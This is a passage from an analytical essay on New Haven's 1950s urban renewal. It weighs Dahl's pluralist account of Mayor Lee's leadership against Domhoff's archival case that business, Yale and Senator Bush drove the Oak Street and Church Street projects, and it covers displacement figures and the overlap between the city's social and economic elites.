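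Lee won the mayoral election in 1953, took office in January 1954, and appointed the Citizens Action Commission that year. In early 1955 he put Edward Logue in charge of redevelopment, and Ralph Taylor became director of the Redevelopment Agency. Logue was born in Philadelphia. He had studied at Yale College and Yale Law School (Cohen 2020, *Learning Lessons from the Urban Renewal Era*).

The three men divided the work loosely and conferred constantly. Lee decided what was politically possible, dealt with the party and the voters, and recruited prominent supporters. Logue coordinated the city departments and pushed projects through negotiations with developers and federal officials. Taylor ran the agency and oversaw the detailed planning, purchases and applications.

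In November 1955, Lee won re-election with 65 percent of the vote. The new buildings had not yet gone up, so voters were judging his plans and his personality more than any results. In *Who Governs?*, Dahl treats 1955 as a critical election because leaders took the result as a sign that voters wanted a certain line of policy, or would at least accept it. Politicians who had seen redevelopment as a risk could now see it as a way to win votes.

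By the summer of 1957, the city had almost finished demolishing Oak Street. The project covered 42 acres and would cost about $40 million in public and private money. The telephone company was putting up a $10 million building there, alongside apartments and stores. Lee then announced an $85 million plan for 96 acres around Church Street, downtown, with new stores and an 18-story building for a hotel and offices. The main developer was Roger Stevens, a New York real-estate broker who had helped buy the Empire State Building. That November, Lee again won 65 percent of the vote.

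By 1950 New Haven had the plans, the agency and the federal law it needed for redevelopment, but demolition began only after Lee took office. Dahl concluded from this that redevelopment had needed an ambitious politician to tie his career to it. Domhoff instead credits changes in the law and earlier initiative by business and Yale.

### What the Citizens Action Commission did

The Commission's members included bankers, manufacturers, union leaders and Yale officials. Including its many subcommittees, it had about 500 people. Its chairman in 1957 was Lucius Rowe, a Republican who headed the telephone company. Lee boasted to Dahl about the members, in a passage Stone and Whelan reproduce: "We've got the biggest muscles, the biggest set of muscles in New Haven." He said they controlled wealth, industries and banks, led unions, and had gained prestige through years of charity work.

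Dahl's team asked the group's members what they had done. Apart from a few minor instances, they could not recall having initiated, blocked or altered a proposal that Lee and Logue brought to them. Logue's staff prepared and explained the plans, and the members approved them. A reader of Hunter's book might have expected the group to give the mayor orders instead. The members' testimony deserves some weight because prominent people seldom understate their own importance and because the members had different interests. However, all of them had reason to speak well of a program they had endorsed.

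The Commission was still useful to Lee. City Ethics, a website on local government, quotes Dahl's view that its regular endorsements made the program appear nonpartisan and "virtually nullified the effectiveness of partisan attacks". Republicans could not easily call redevelopment a Democratic scheme when a leading Republican businessman chaired the Commission, and union members who suspected a gift to the banks could see that union leaders belonged to it too. The Commission also helped the city meet the Housing Act of 1954, which required cities to show that citizens from the whole community were taking part in planning. A body of 500 people was good evidence of that.

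Dahl did not infer from the Commission's passivity that its members had no influence. Lee and Logue knew they would have to justify every proposal to the members, so they shaped the proposals to win approval. Dahl thought the lack of opposition probably came less from Lee's persuasiveness than from his skill in judging what the members already believed and would accept. This is a clear case of anticipated reaction, which the count of 57 successes barely reflects. Dahl had little evidence on which projects the staff had considered and abandoned, so it is uncertain how much influence the members had.

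He concluded that support from the Economic Notables was necessary for redevelopment in New Haven but not sufficient. The evidence that it was not sufficient is fairly good, since many business leaders had favored rebuilding downtown under Celentano and little got built. The evidence that it was necessary is weaker, because Lee never tested this by proceeding against united business opposition. That their support was necessary is still a reasonable inference, given how much the program needed private investors and bank loans.

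Calling business necessary but not sufficient also doesn't rank it below the mayor. Federal grants fit the same description, and on Dahl's own account so did Lee, who could not have carried out the program without money or investors. Dahl could argue that Lee deserved special credit because he was what had been missing before 1954. That explains why the program started when it did, but it is weaker evidence of who had the most control over its contents.

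### The executive-centered coalition

The Commission was part of a larger alliance that included the Democratic organization, city officials, business leaders, unions and Yale, all of which had something to gain. Downtown firms hoped for more customers and higher property values, and some got new sites, including one on Oak Street for Rowe's telephone company. The building trades could expect years of construction work. Yale got land and the clearance of Oak Street. Domhoff, partly following Clarence Stone, notes that the party got patronage to hand out, the young professionals on Lee's staff got a chance to use their skills, and Lee got publicity and the hope of higher office.

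Members did not always get their way on price. According to TIME, Yale offered $1.9 million for the three old high schools next to its campus, but Lee held out for $3 million and got it. The final price, 58 percent above the offer, suggests that Lee did more than serve the university's interests. But because buyers commonly start low and Yale got the land it wanted, the sale shows only that Lee could bargain hard with a partner, and leaves open whether he could refuse one.

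Dahl considered five ways in which a city's leaders might coordinate their policies:

| Pattern | Who coordinates | What happens when leaders disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Covert integration by the Economic Notables | Wealthy executives, meeting in private | They settle the matter among themselves |
| Executive-centered coalition | An elected chief executive | The executive reconciles the partners' aims |
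| Coalition of chieftains | Several leaders of roughly equal standing | They negotiate and trade favors |
| Independent sovereignties with spheres of influence | Nobody, since each group runs its own field | They bargain quietly and respect one another's fields |
| Rival sovereignties | Nobody | They fight it out through elections, courts or official votes |

Dahl rejected the first pattern for New Haven but found all the others there at different times or in different fields. Until 1953, separate groups mostly ran their own affairs and left one another alone. A coalition of chieftains then governed briefly before Lee built his executive-centered coalition. The two political parties fought each other throughout.

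The first two patterns lead to different expectations about reform. If a business elite rules in secret through its wealth, elections cannot change much. In an executive-centered coalition, public office and popularity with voters are independent sources of influence, so a reformer who wins an election can use them to change policy. Such a coalition is also less durable than a business elite, which keeps its wealth whoever is mayor. The coalition can weaken or fall apart when the executive can no longer reconcile the partners' goals.

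An executive-centered coalition differs from a coalition of chieftains in degree. In both, leaders with different interests cooperate, but in an executive-centered coalition the others depend more on the executive to keep their influence than the executive depends on them. Lee's part in all three issue-areas puts him at the center, but it doesn't establish that the others needed him more than he needed them. A bank with other places to lend could withdraw from redevelopment more easily than Lee could, and Golden had defied Lee over the charter and kept his own position.

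Stone (1993), in *Urban Regimes and the Capacity to Govern*, accepts that such a coalition existed but explains it differently. He argues that Dahl took winning office to give a mayor enough authority to govern, as long as the voters stay satisfied. In Stone's view, a city's prosperity depends on private investment, and officials cannot order anyone to invest. A mayor who wants to do something difficult must therefore find partners who control the necessary money, land and expertise. Stone calls this arrangement an urban regime. A mayor's governing partners may not be the people who elected the mayor, because votes and investment capital often belong to different groups.

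The two theories differ most on what would have happened if voters had wanted something else. In Dahl's theory, a mayor elected to build cheap housing could have put together another coalition to do it. In Stone's, the mayor would also have needed partners with the means to build it, who might have been much harder to find than partners for stores and offices. New Haven's record does not settle this because Lee never attempted such a program in the years Dahl studied. Stone's view does fit what happened in other cities. Lee did not have to invent his partnership with business, since Stone and Whelan describe similar alliances between city halls and downtown business in Chicago, Boston, Pittsburgh and St. Louis after the Second World War.

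### The people who had to move

Dahl studied who had influence over redevelopment and expressly set aside whether it was good for New Haven. A researcher can study influence without approving of the results, but this approach meant that he counted clearing a neighborhood as a success for the people who proposed it, whatever happened to the residents, most of whom had neither proposed nor vetoed anything.

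Oak Street alone displaced more than 880 families and 350 businesses, according to an article that Planetizen (2025) quotes. QU Journalism's *How New Haven's urban renewal in the 1960s continues to influence the city*, which draws on Mandi Isaacs Jackson's history *Model City Blues* (2008), puts the total for the whole program at 7,704 families, or 22,496 people, by 1969. That equals about one-seventh of the city's 1950 population. (*Richard Lee's Urban Renewal in New Haven* gives a much lower figure, almost 8,000 people, probably because it confuses people with households.) The program also removed over 2,200 businesses, almost 800 of them for the Church Street project. Many were presumably small shops, and the people who ran them had far less say than the executives on the Commission.

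Accounts differ on who lived around Oak Street. A Rutgers-Camden post on the highway places most of the lost homes in a predominantly Black area called the Hill. The New Journal's *Demolishing Oak Street* (2022) describes a working-class community with many Italian and Jewish immigrants and some Black families. Official figures for the early years of the program fit a mixed population better. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Family Relocation Under Urban Renewal in Connecticut* (1963) reports that 42 percent of the 1,853 families New Haven had relocated by September 1962 were nonwhite. Nonwhite families made up 27 percent of the 12,540 that the city then expected to displace, so they were overrepresented among those who had to move first.

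The city had legal duties to these families. The commission's Connecticut committee explained that before 1949, a local authority clearing a site did not have to find housing for the residents. The 1949 Act required cities to try to place them in housing of an acceptable standard, and the 1954 Act required plans for "decent, safe and sanitary housing".

To learn how relocation had worked, the committee tried to interview 720 relocated families in five Connecticut cities in early 1963 and reached 351. Of the 203 New Haven families in the sample, it reached 100, and another 45 had already left the addresses that the relocation office supplied. Families who had moved again may well have been the least satisfied with their new homes. If so, the interviews would make relocation look better than it was.

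Across the five cities, relocation tended to break up racially mixed neighborhoods. White families mostly moved to areas that were entirely or largely white, and the great majority of Black families moved to areas where at least half the residents were Black. The committee concluded that relocation would perpetuate segregation unless local officials worked against it. Some of this would have happened without renewal, since white families were already leaving for the suburbs, but the program forced thousands of households to move at once into a housing market that discriminated by race.

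Not all the demolished buildings were slums. Paprika!'s *History Repeating*, an article on Church Street, quotes a former resident: "It was a safe area and they knocked my house down." The Redevelopment Agency admitted that some sound buildings on Oak Street would be demolished, and compared this to "cutting a rotten spot from an apple", which also removes some good fruit.

Dahl described redevelopment as benefiting citizens in general, though he accepted that downtown property owners gained especially. The burdens were much less widely shared. A majority can vote for a program whose heaviest burdens fall on one citizen in seven, so Lee's 65 percent of the vote in 1957 is good evidence that the program was popular, but not that the people it displaced consented to it.

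Later historians have been more critical of the program than the magazines of the 1950s were, but they don't simply cast its planners as villains. Lizabeth Cohen, who spent years studying Logue's papers, told the New Haven Independent that events were more complicated than people believe, and she still sees government as part of the solution to cities' problems. In *From Renewal Czar of New Haven to Collaborative Colleague in the South Bronx*, she follows Logue to New York, where he came to work with residents instead of planning for them. The highway through Oak Street never reached the towns beyond New Haven because residents protested against losing more homes and shops. In 2013 the city began a project to replace the completed section with streets people can walk and cycle along.

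## What the archives showed about business and Yale

Domhoff tested Dahl's account of redevelopment more thoroughly than anyone else, first in a 1978 book, *Who Really Rules?*, and later online. He retraced the Oak Street and Church Street projects through records that Dahl had not used or could not get: minutes of the Chamber of Commerce, files of the City Plan Commission and the Redevelopment Agency, and the papers of the planner Maurice Rotival. He also interviewed planners, business leaders, Lee and Logue, and used the transcripts of Dahl's interviews. Starting in the 1990s, he also drew on Lee's and Logue's correspondence with Washington.

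Domhoff believes that a growth coalition ran New Haven. By this he means an alliance of landowners and others who want higher returns from a city's land and buildings. Neighborhoods and environmentalists oppose it most often. He asked who was behind redevelopment, why it took off in 1954 and 1955, and why New Haven got so much federal money. Dahl had answered all three questions mainly by pointing to the skill of Lee and his aides.

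### Plans older than the mayor

In 1941 the City Plan Commission hired Rotival and two younger colleagues to draw up a plan for New Haven. Angus Fraser, a telephone company executive, chaired the commission. He and the Chamber's director had pressed for a plan despite the mayor's worries about the cost. Domhoff interviewed three planners close to the study, who all remembered the Chamber's leaders taking great interest in it. Rotival's second report, in 1943, set aside the Oak Street area for institutions. In 1944 the architect Douglas Orr, whose clients included Yale, the hospital and the telephone company, advised against low-rent housing there because the land was too valuable. He divided the land among the business district, highways, professional buildings, and housing for people who worked or studied at the hospital and university.

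The two plans show that business leaders took an interest in redevelopment a decade before Lee's election, and that the main uses of the Oak Street land were not his idea. They are weaker evidence of interest from Yale. When the commission asked the university in 1941 how it expected to grow, Yale replied that it had no plans to. Domhoff reports that he searched the files of Yale's administrators and found no sign that senior officials cared about the city's planning at that time. Rotival, a visiting professor, wanted to protect Yale from the slums around it, but the university had not asked him to.

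Yale's needs changed after the war, and in 1947 its trustees appointed a committee to study what the university would require, led by one of the trustees, the Wall Street banker Prescott Bush. In its January 1950 report, the committee called for $80 million in gifts over ten years and complained that medical students lived too far from the hospital. The next year, the Redevelopment Agency asked Rotival to update his plans, and he again proposed redeveloping Oak Street, this time with high-rise apartments for students. Agency representatives met top Yale officials in October 1951. Yale's president, Whitney Griswold, then made an old college friend, the lawyer Morris Tyler, his go-between with the agency. In October 1953 Tyler's alumni committee reported that the idea of Yale developing twelve acres at Oak Street looked promising.

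These contacts began two years before Lee's election, so he cannot have brought Yale and the agency together. But the agency and its planner made the first move in 1951, and Yale responded to a proposal that suited it. The meeting also took place under Celentano, the Republican mayor whom Dahl held partly responsible for the delays. Celentano's agency had already begun looking for a buyer.

The search for a buyer mattered because a city applying for federal money had to show that some private institution would buy the cleared land. Griswold told Dahl that Lee and Logue had testified "again and again" that Oak Street would have "died aborning" without Yale's offer to bid. Domhoff calls this a smoking gun in Dahl's own data. Griswold's account is good evidence that Yale's offer was important, because he was describing a known federal requirement and public statements by Lee and Logue that went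 against their interest in taking the credit.

It is less certain that Yale was irreplaceable. By the 1957 auction, other developers wanted the land enough to outbid the university. Yale stopped at $1.15 million, only $100,000 below the most the winner was willing to pay. But those developers came forward when the project was already well advanced, and in 1953 Yale may have been the only apparent buyer.

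Dahl had thought Yale politically weak because its professors disagreed about politics, most of its staff lived outside the city, and its large holdings of tax-free land made its officials afraid of local controversy. Griswold's interview supports the last point, since he was relieved that after the auction nobody could accuse Yale of taking more prime land off the tax roll. These reasons explain why Yale avoided public fights, but a university can avoid them and still be the buyer an application needs to succeed.

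### The Chamber's lunch with Lee

Lee won the election on November 3, 1953. According to the Chamber's minutes for November 9, four of its leaders had met the city planner, Norris Andrews, to find out how they could press the state highway commissioner for decisions. Andrews told them of two obstacles. The state's highest court had yet to rule on whether the redevelopment law was constitutional, and nobody had settled whether the city or the state would pay for the highway through Oak Street. The next day the leaders decided to ask Lee for a meeting to explain the program and urge him to get it moving.

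Five officers of the Chamber explained the whole program to Lee over lunch at the New Haven Lawn Club on November 19. Lee said he entirely agreed with a program for action. One of the officers promised him their full cooperation and said the Chamber would do anything possible to get a steam shovel to work.

This is the strongest evidence in the restudy. The Chamber's secretary wrote the minutes for internal use, before the program became famous. Business leaders would hardly have arranged a lunch to overcome Lee's doubts if they had needed him to overcome theirs. Lee's advisers told Dahl much the same. Logue recalled that the Chamber was anxious to set up its own citizens' commission, and Eugene Rostow of the Yale Law School called it "very eager to get in and take over." Neither man had a reason to exaggerate this eagerness, because it made winning business support less of an achievement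 for Lee. Dahl wrote that Lee had to "wheedle, cajole, recruit" and bargain endlessly to get that support, which is wrong as a description of how the Chamber's leaders felt about redevelopment in general.

Domhoff overstates his case, though, when he says Dahl claimed that business leaders were not interested in redevelopment. Dahl's point was that the Economic Notables cared about saving downtown but could not agree on how. Some of Domhoff's own evidence supports this. The developer Roger Stevens first planned to rebuild Church Street entirely with private money, but the plan collapsed because some local businessmen held out for high prices. Later the major owners fought over the best sites. Domhoff concedes that the top business leaders could not bring landowners and shopkeepers together, and that most of them stood by while Lee's staff and Bush dealt with Washington.

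The lunch also suggests that the Citizens Action Commission's passivity is poor evidence of how strong business was. According to the minutes Domhoff quotes, Lee told the Chamber's officers that the chief purpose of a large citizens' committee would be to sell the program to the public. If everyone intended the commission for publicity, it would have looked passive whether business was weak or strong.

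The same interviews describe a disagreement that supports Dahl. The Chamber wanted to sponsor the commission itself, and some of its leaders doubted that schools, housing or health belonged in the commission's work. Lee and his advisers kept control of the commission, put union leaders and liberals on it and gave it the broader task. However, ten of the 18 original members belonged to the Chamber, and the first chairman, Carl Freese, was a savings-bank president and a former head of the Chamber. The Chamber's retired director also did not remember any such dispute. Still, if Logue and Lee described the dispute accurately, Lee was not merely carrying out a business program, because the two sides wanted different things and he got most of what he wanted, as Dahl's 1958 test requires.

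The minutes also partly support Domhoff's view that the timing depended on federal law, the state court and the highway authorities. They show that planners saw the court case and the highway as obstacles in 1953, so it is unfair to blame the delay on Celentano's lack of drive. But even with the obstacles removed, the city still had to prepare an application. Lee and Logue replaced the agency's director, whose paperwork Domhoff agrees was poor. They also kept pressing the highway department for a longer road, although its engineers saw no traffic that would justify one. The changes in the law explain why nobody cleared Oak Street in 1952, while the work of Lee's team helps explain why New Haven was ready to use those changes so quickly.

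### What the bank wanted on Church Street

After Stevens's private scheme failed, Lee and Logue considered rebuilding small parts of downtown one at a time with federal aid. In the spring of 1956 Logue discussed the plans with six men in the president's office at the First New Haven National Bank, which held half of the city's commercial bank assets. Logue told Dahl that the men said the bank was interested only if the city did the job "right" and left Orange Street at its existing width. Logue answered that such a project would have to depend completely on federal money, and that Lee could not carry it without strong business support.

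Harold Grabino, a lawyer on Logue's staff, gave one of Dahl's assistants a similar account. He said the bank would support the plan if the city made it "a really big thing", partly because a small project wasn't worth the trouble of moving the bank's offices. The city generally intended to lease land in the area, but Grabino expected the bank to get its site outright because it wanted to own the land. He placed the bank "at the top of the power structure." The assistant noted that this sounded like a quotation from Hunter.

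In Dahl's book, by contrast, Logue drew the project's boundaries on a map late one night, Lee accepted them, and the two kept the plan secret for months while they tested whether it would work. Domhoff considers this probably the most inaccurate interpretation in the book, because it leaves out the bank's conditions. The omission is serious because Dahl had heard about the conditions from Logue himself, and because it affects the explanation of the project's size, which Dahl found so daring.

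Both accounts can still be true. The bank asked for something bigger, and Logue decided which streets it would include. Dahl's passage about the map gives no date for it. If Logue drew the boundaries after the meeting, he was filling in the details of the bank's demand. If he had already sketched them, the bank may have given him the backing he needed for a plan he already preferred. A dated copy of the map would help settle which came first. Logue himself thought the site was obvious from the city's earlier planning, so neither he nor the bank can claim to have discovered it.

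Yale's largest contribution to Church Street came later. Disputes over sites and protests by shopkeepers delayed the work until the developer withdrew, and in 1962 Lee and Logue turned to Yale for a $4.5 million loan. According to Wolfinger, during these negotiations Lee met a Yale trustee who was also a director of Macy's, and through him arranged for Macy's to build a $5 million department store. Dahl could not have reported this in 1961. These events support the view that Yale helped the project continue, but not that Yale designed it.

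### Senator Bush and the federal money

Prescott Bush won a seat in the US Senate in 1952 as a Republican. He joined the Banking and Currency Committee, which oversaw redevelopment, and co-sponsored the 1954 changes to the law while still a Yale trustee. In March 1955 the head of the federal Housing and Home Finance Agency replied to Bush's inquiry about New Haven's application. He wrote that the city could legally add two blocks to the Oak Street project, and that there seemed to be no obstacle to providing land for Yale housing, the telephone company and the hospital. Federal approval arrived a week before that year's mayoral election, and Bush announced it at a joint press conference with Lee, a Democrat.

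The letter proves that Bush took an interest and got a prompt, favorable answer, but not that the agency would otherwise have refused. His part in Church Street is easier to establish. The law was meant for slums, and Church Street was a business district, so to qualify, the planners included four residential blocks that did not really fit. Ralph Taylor, who ran the Redevelopment Agency, admitted to Dahl that this was a "perversion" of the idea behind the program. He said they had to put pressure on Bush, who was "most helpful in getting it out." Dahl said he had forgotten to ask Logue about this and didn't understand why Bush had helped. Taylor mentioned Bush's seat on the committee and his connection with Yale. When Bush came to town for trustees' meetings, Lee and Logue managed to have lunch with him at Mory's, a Yale club, and the staff prepared publications just for him. Domhoff later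 found many letters about Church Street between Bush, the city and the federal agency.

The approval was worth a great deal. Domhoff puts the federal money for Church Street at a $13.3 million grant and a $25.8 million loan, which add up to roughly the $39 million that TIME reported in 1957. If the grant covered the usual two-thirds of the net cost, the city's third was about $6.65 million. The $7 million the city planned to spend on parking could have covered that share if all of it qualified.

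Any reconstruction of the Church Street project should therefore include Bush, and Dahl did not give him the role that Taylor's testimony warranted. But in Taylor's account, the city's staff asked Bush for help with their own plan. This is evidence that Bush used his connections to help the city, and weaker evidence that he or Yale decided what it would build.

Domhoff goes further, arguing that New Haven owed its unusually large grants almost entirely to Yale, above all through Bush. He supports this with data through 1972 on federal renewal money per resident.

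| Place | Dollars per resident |
|---|---|
| New Haven | 1,018 |
| Newark | 453 |
| Boston | 409 |
| Connecticut | 175 |
| Alaska | 166 |
| Connecticut without New Haven | 132 |
| Massachusetts | 110 |
| Pennsylvania | 95 |
| New Jersey | 72 |
| New York | 70 |

Connecticut ranked first among the states, and would still have ranked second without New Haven. Domhoff reasons that one mayor could not have achieved this for the whole state unless he had "some kind of contagion effect", but a senator could have.

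A fairer comparison excludes the leading city from each state's figures. Boston had about 640,000 people in 1970 and Massachusetts about 5.7 million, so the rest of Massachusetts received roughly $72 per resident. The rest of Connecticut received $132, or about 1.8 times as much. This strengthens Domhoff's claim that something favored Connecticut as a whole. With the same advantage, Boston would have received about $750 per resident instead of $409. A statewide influence could thus account for more than half of New Haven's lead over Boston. The remaining $270 or so per resident would have some other cause, such as Lee's staff or special help from Bush.

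It is harder to show that Bush was the statewide influence. He told an oral historian that he had served on the committee for ten years, which means he left in about 1963, but the figures run to 1972. State aid or a large number of old industrial towns might also have raised Connecticut's total. Contagion is more plausible than Domhoff suggests, because officials in other cities could have copied New Haven's applications or hired people it had trained. The more Bush did for all of Connecticut, the less his tie to Yale explains, since Bridgeport and Waterbury had no comparable university among their sponsors.

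Yearly figures would be a better test. If Bush made the difference, Connecticut's lead over similar states should have grown while he was on the committee and shrunk after he left. If Lee's staff made the difference, New Haven should have kept its lead over other Connecticut cities after Bush left.

### The replies

Dahl reviewed Domhoff's book in *Social Science Quarterly* in 1979. In Domhoff's hostile account of the review, Dahl accused him of leaving Jews and Italians out of the local upper class, when the city's social clubs had kept them out. Domhoff also says Dahl took the charge from a draft by Polsby, who later revised it. The dispute concerns the club and directorship lists Domhoff used to define the elite, and does not affect the minutes of November 1953 or Logue's account of the bank.

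Polsby (1980) answered the following year in the enlarged second edition of *Community Power and Political Theory*, which defended the pluralist position on evidence and inference. As Stone summarizes the book, Polsby held that coalitions are unstable, that short-term conflicts between particular interests matter more than class, and that a researcher should not overrule what people say they want. This argument bears on Domhoff's coalition. Yale and a Democratic businessman's partners competed for the Oak Street apartments, downtown owners competed for sites, and the businessmen who held out for high prices wrecked Stevens's first scheme. If these people formed a ruling group, its members often could not agree on who should profit.

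Domhoff can reply that they all wanted the land cleared and were arguing only over shares. That is true of Yale and its rivals at the auction, but less true of the holdouts, whose prices stopped the private project. The coalition's members agreed enough to support a common program, but somebody had to hold them together, and both Domhoff and Dahl say that Lee and his aides did much of that work.

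Wolfinger's account is closer to Domhoff's than the tone of the dispute suggests. In a sentence that Stone quotes, Wolfinger attributed the start, development and survival of the Church Street project to four advantages of Lee's administration: its technical skill, its talent for public relations, Lee's control of his government and party, and his alliance with businessmen and Yale. He did not deny that the project needed the alliance, but he counted it among the mayor's assets, while Domhoff treats Lee as an asset to the businessmen and Yale.

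Douglas Rae, a political scientist at Yale, returned to the subject in *City: Urbanism and Its End* (2003). According to Domhoff, Rae deplored the harm redevelopment did to poor residents, especially Black residents, but still thought Dahl was right about how the program came about. Shelterforce's *The Rebirth of Urbanism* (2005), a review of the book, quotes Rae's description of Lee's team as "the smartest and most arrogant people who had ever served" in managing so modest a city. The reviewer, who had played a small part in the program when barely out of his teens, found the phrase apt. Rae's views are consistent, since the harm the program did is no evidence that someone other than Lee and Logue led it. But who received the cleared land is some evidence of whose goals the program served, and Dahl's account is weakest on this part of Domhoff's case.

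### Scoring Church Street again

The documents show that business leaders were willing, even impatient. Whether business and Yale directed the program depends on what a researcher counts as initiative. The table lists who gets the main credit for Church Street under each of four rules.

| What counts as initiative | Who gets the main credit | What Lee and his staff get |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and scale | The bank for the scale; earlier planners and the Chamber for the aim and the site | A share, for taking up the plan again |
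| Supplying what the project could not do without | The federal agency, with Bush's help; the bank; from 1962, Yale and Macy's | A share, for the city's power to force sales and its spending on parking |
| Drawing up the plan and carrying it out | Lee, Logue and Taylor | Nearly all of it |
| Proposals and vetoes, as in Dahl's Appendix B | Lee and Logue for the adopted plan; the bank for stopping the smaller one and getting a larger one | One success and one defeat |

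Domhoff's case is strongest under the first rule, but even that rule gives Yale little credit for Church Street, because there is no sign that Yale set the project's aims. Yale has a much better claim to credit for Oak Street, where it wanted housing and offered to buy the land. Lumping "business and Yale" together hides this difference.

Under the second rule, so many participants share the credit that no one stands out. The federal government put in the most money, yet nobody thinks officials in Washington ran New Haven. *Power in New Haven* raises the same difficulty about a sponsor who cannot succeed without someone else's power. A resource counts for more when its owner attaches conditions, as the bank did, than when the owner merely approves an application. How easily a resource could be replaced also matters. Lee might have found another lender in 1962, but probably not another federal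 housing agency.

The third rule produces Dahl's version. It fits what most people mean by running a program, and Domhoff accepts that version as a description of what Lee and Logue did once they had taken over. But under this rule, an architect who builds exactly what a client orders would get all the credit for the house.

Even without changes, Dahl's published rule credits the bank with two successes, because its refusal to support a modest project counts as a veto and the larger project it asked for went ahead. If Dahl's tally contained neither event, adding them would raise the total from 57 successes to 59, and Lee and Logue would still have about 28, or 47 percent. The correction changes the explanation of Church Street, the largest project on the list, but barely changes the ranking, because the tally counts that project as one success among dozens despite its size.

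Domhoff concludes that the bank and Yale "ruled" while Lee and Logue "governed". In effect, he uses the first two rules to decide who ruled and the third to decide who governed. Stone, who thinks the coalition's worth lay in its capacity to act, would not expect the credit to divide so neatly. Cases in which Lee wanted one thing and the bank or Yale another would help decide between these views, whereas more letters about who thought of what would not. The restudy has few such cases. Lee prevailed over the Chamber on the Citizens Action Commission. At the Oak Street auction he and Yale were on the same side, and both gave way to rival developers and the federal agency. On Church Street the bank got its larger project, but nobody recorded whether Lee would have preferred the smaller one.

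The small shopkeepers on Church Street get no credit under any of the four rules. Some learned from the newspapers that they would lose their premises, and their protests and lawsuits failed to stop the project. Dahl's method would count this as a defeat for them. But the delays they helped to cause drove out the developer and led the city to ask Yale for money, so they affected the project a good deal without getting anything they wanted.

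## Comparing decision-makers with the social and economic elites

Dahl's last step was to check whether the people who had prevailed in each issue-area came from one group. Finding different leaders in redevelopment, the schools and the parties did not settle this. *Who Governs?* acknowledges that different leaders may still come from a single layer of society and want much the same things. If a banker led in redevelopment, his brother in the schools and his lawyer in a party, a tally would show three specialists but not the ties between them.

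Dahl therefore asked which social strata the leaders and subleaders came from, whether the strata were the same in every field, how far the leaders agreed, and how they settled their disagreements. Checking names against lists of the elite helps answer the questions about origins, but a researcher can learn about agreement only from the decisions themselves.

### The two lists

The Social Notables were 231 families who had attended the debutante ball at the New Haven Lawn Club in 1951, 1958 or 1959. The 238 Economic Notables were individuals, and Domhoff reproduces the rules for choosing them. A person qualified by being any of the following:

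1. the president or chairman of a corporation whose New Haven property was among the city's fifty highest assessments in any year from 1953 to 1957;
2. an owner of property in the city assessed at $250,000 or more in those years;
3. a director of at least three firms of a certain size (an assessment of $250,000, or 50 employees in manufacturing, or 25 in retailing);
4. a director of any New Haven bank.

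Assessments in 1957 averaged about 49 percent of sale prices, so $250,000 on the city's books meant property worth roughly half a million dollars.

The rules for inclusion are uneven. A director of one small savings bank qualified, while someone on the boards of two large manufacturers did not, unless he met another rule. Domhoff calls the resulting list a "grab bag" that cannot show whether the downtown business community was cohesive. He is right, but Dahl was also using the list to see whether prominent business people held public posts. A broad list gives a researcher more chances to find such people in office, so a failure to find them is more convincing.

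The social list is narrower. Even an old family had less reason to attend if it had no daughter of the right age, so three years of guest lists would probably miss many such families.

Only 24 people were on both lists, about 10 percent of each. Wolfinger reasonably concluded that this cast some doubt on the critics' habit of treating the two groups as identical.

### How many notables took part

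Of the 50 people who passed Dahl's test of influence by successfully proposing or blocking something, eight were Social Notables. Among the Economic Notables, 48 held posts in redevelopment, six held party posts and none held a post in the schools.

These figures measure different things, because the 50 had affected an outcome, at least by Dahl's scoring, while a post might mean only a seat on a subcommittee. Lee had deliberately recruited prominent people for the Citizens Action Commission, which had about 500 members, so the 48 may reflect his need for business support as much as their own wish to direct the program. Counting the people among the 50 also gives someone with one success the same weight as Lee, so the notables' share of all the successes would be a better measure.

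Leaders and subleaders also mostly kept to one issue-area, with Lee the chief exception. Some of this specialization comes with the jobs, since a school superintendent is unlikely to also run a slum-clearance agency, even in a city where the same few bankers picked the heads of both. Specialization is strong evidence against the idea that one small group personally made the decisions in every field, but much weaker evidence against the idea that one group chose the specialists. To test the second idea, a researcher has to find out who appointed the specialists and what happened when they displeased that person. In New Haven, the appointments often trace back to the mayor.

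### Small as a share, large against chance

Is 24 a small overlap? Suppose someone had picked both lists at random from the roughly 100,000 adults in the city. The expected number of people on both would be the product of the list sizes divided by the population:

231 × 238 / 100,000 ≈ 0.55

Chance would therefore put about one person or none on both lists. The actual number was more than forty times the expected number. The result does not depend on the exact population. Only about a third of the notables lived in the city, so a fairer pool would include the suburbs. With 300,000 adults in the pool, the expected overlap falls below 0.2. If each of the 231 families contributed two adults, the original estimate rises only to about 1.1.

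The same calculation applies to leaders and posts, though some of the totals below are assumptions. The figure of 1,000 party posts is a high estimate, since the team's whole mailing list of officeholders had 1,063 names. The parties required their leaders to live in the city, so the party row counts only the 80 or so Economic Notables who probably lived there.

| Comparison | Actual number | Share | Expected by chance |
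|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Notables also on the social list | 24 | 10% of the 238 | 0.5 |
| Social Notables among the leaders | 8 | 16% of the 50 | 0.1 |
| Economic Notables in redevelopment, assuming 500 posts | 48 | 20% of the 238 | 1.2 |
| Resident Economic Notables in the parties, assuming 1,000 posts | 6 | 8% of about 80 | 0.8 |
| Economic Notables in the schools, assuming 100 posts | 0 | 0% of the 238 | 0.2 |

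Even in party politics, which Dahl thought the notables had largely left to others, they held more posts than the same number of ordinary residents probably would have. Their absence from school posts is what one would expect of any 238 people. It is evidence against an elite that ran the schools in person, but it does not show that the notables avoided them more than anyone else did.

The shares matter most for Dahl's question about a ruling elite, because 42 of the 50 leaders came from outside the social elite. The comparison with chance is more useful for judging whether residents had equal chances of becoming leaders. A Social Notable was around 80 times as likely as another adult to be among the 50, or 40 times if each family had two adults. But college graduates or lawyers would probably also be overrepresented compared with chance, and the calculation cannot separate the effect of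 social standing from the effects of schooling, free time or an interest in public affairs.

Two random samples of 231 and 238 people would share about 24 names on average if both came from a pool of about 2,300. The two lists therefore overlap about as much as they would if Dahl had drawn both at random from the most privileged 2 percent or so of the city's adults. On that reading, wealth and social standing went together in the population as a whole, but within the top few thousand, owning a lot of property did little to predict who went to the ball.

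### Domhoff's clubs and boardrooms

Domhoff drew up different lists and got a very different result. He relied on a 1958 study of New Haven by August Hollingshead and Fredrick Redlich, who found that people familiar with the local elite ranked families by their clubs. He defined the upper class as the members of the Lawn Club (about 500 local members), the New Haven Country Club (some 650) and the Graduate Club (a little over 400). After allowing for people who belonged to more than one club, he arrived at roughly 1,350 families, about 0.8 percent of those in New Haven County. Of the 198 couples or individuals at the balls of 1958 and 1959, 70 percent belonged to at least one of the clubs.

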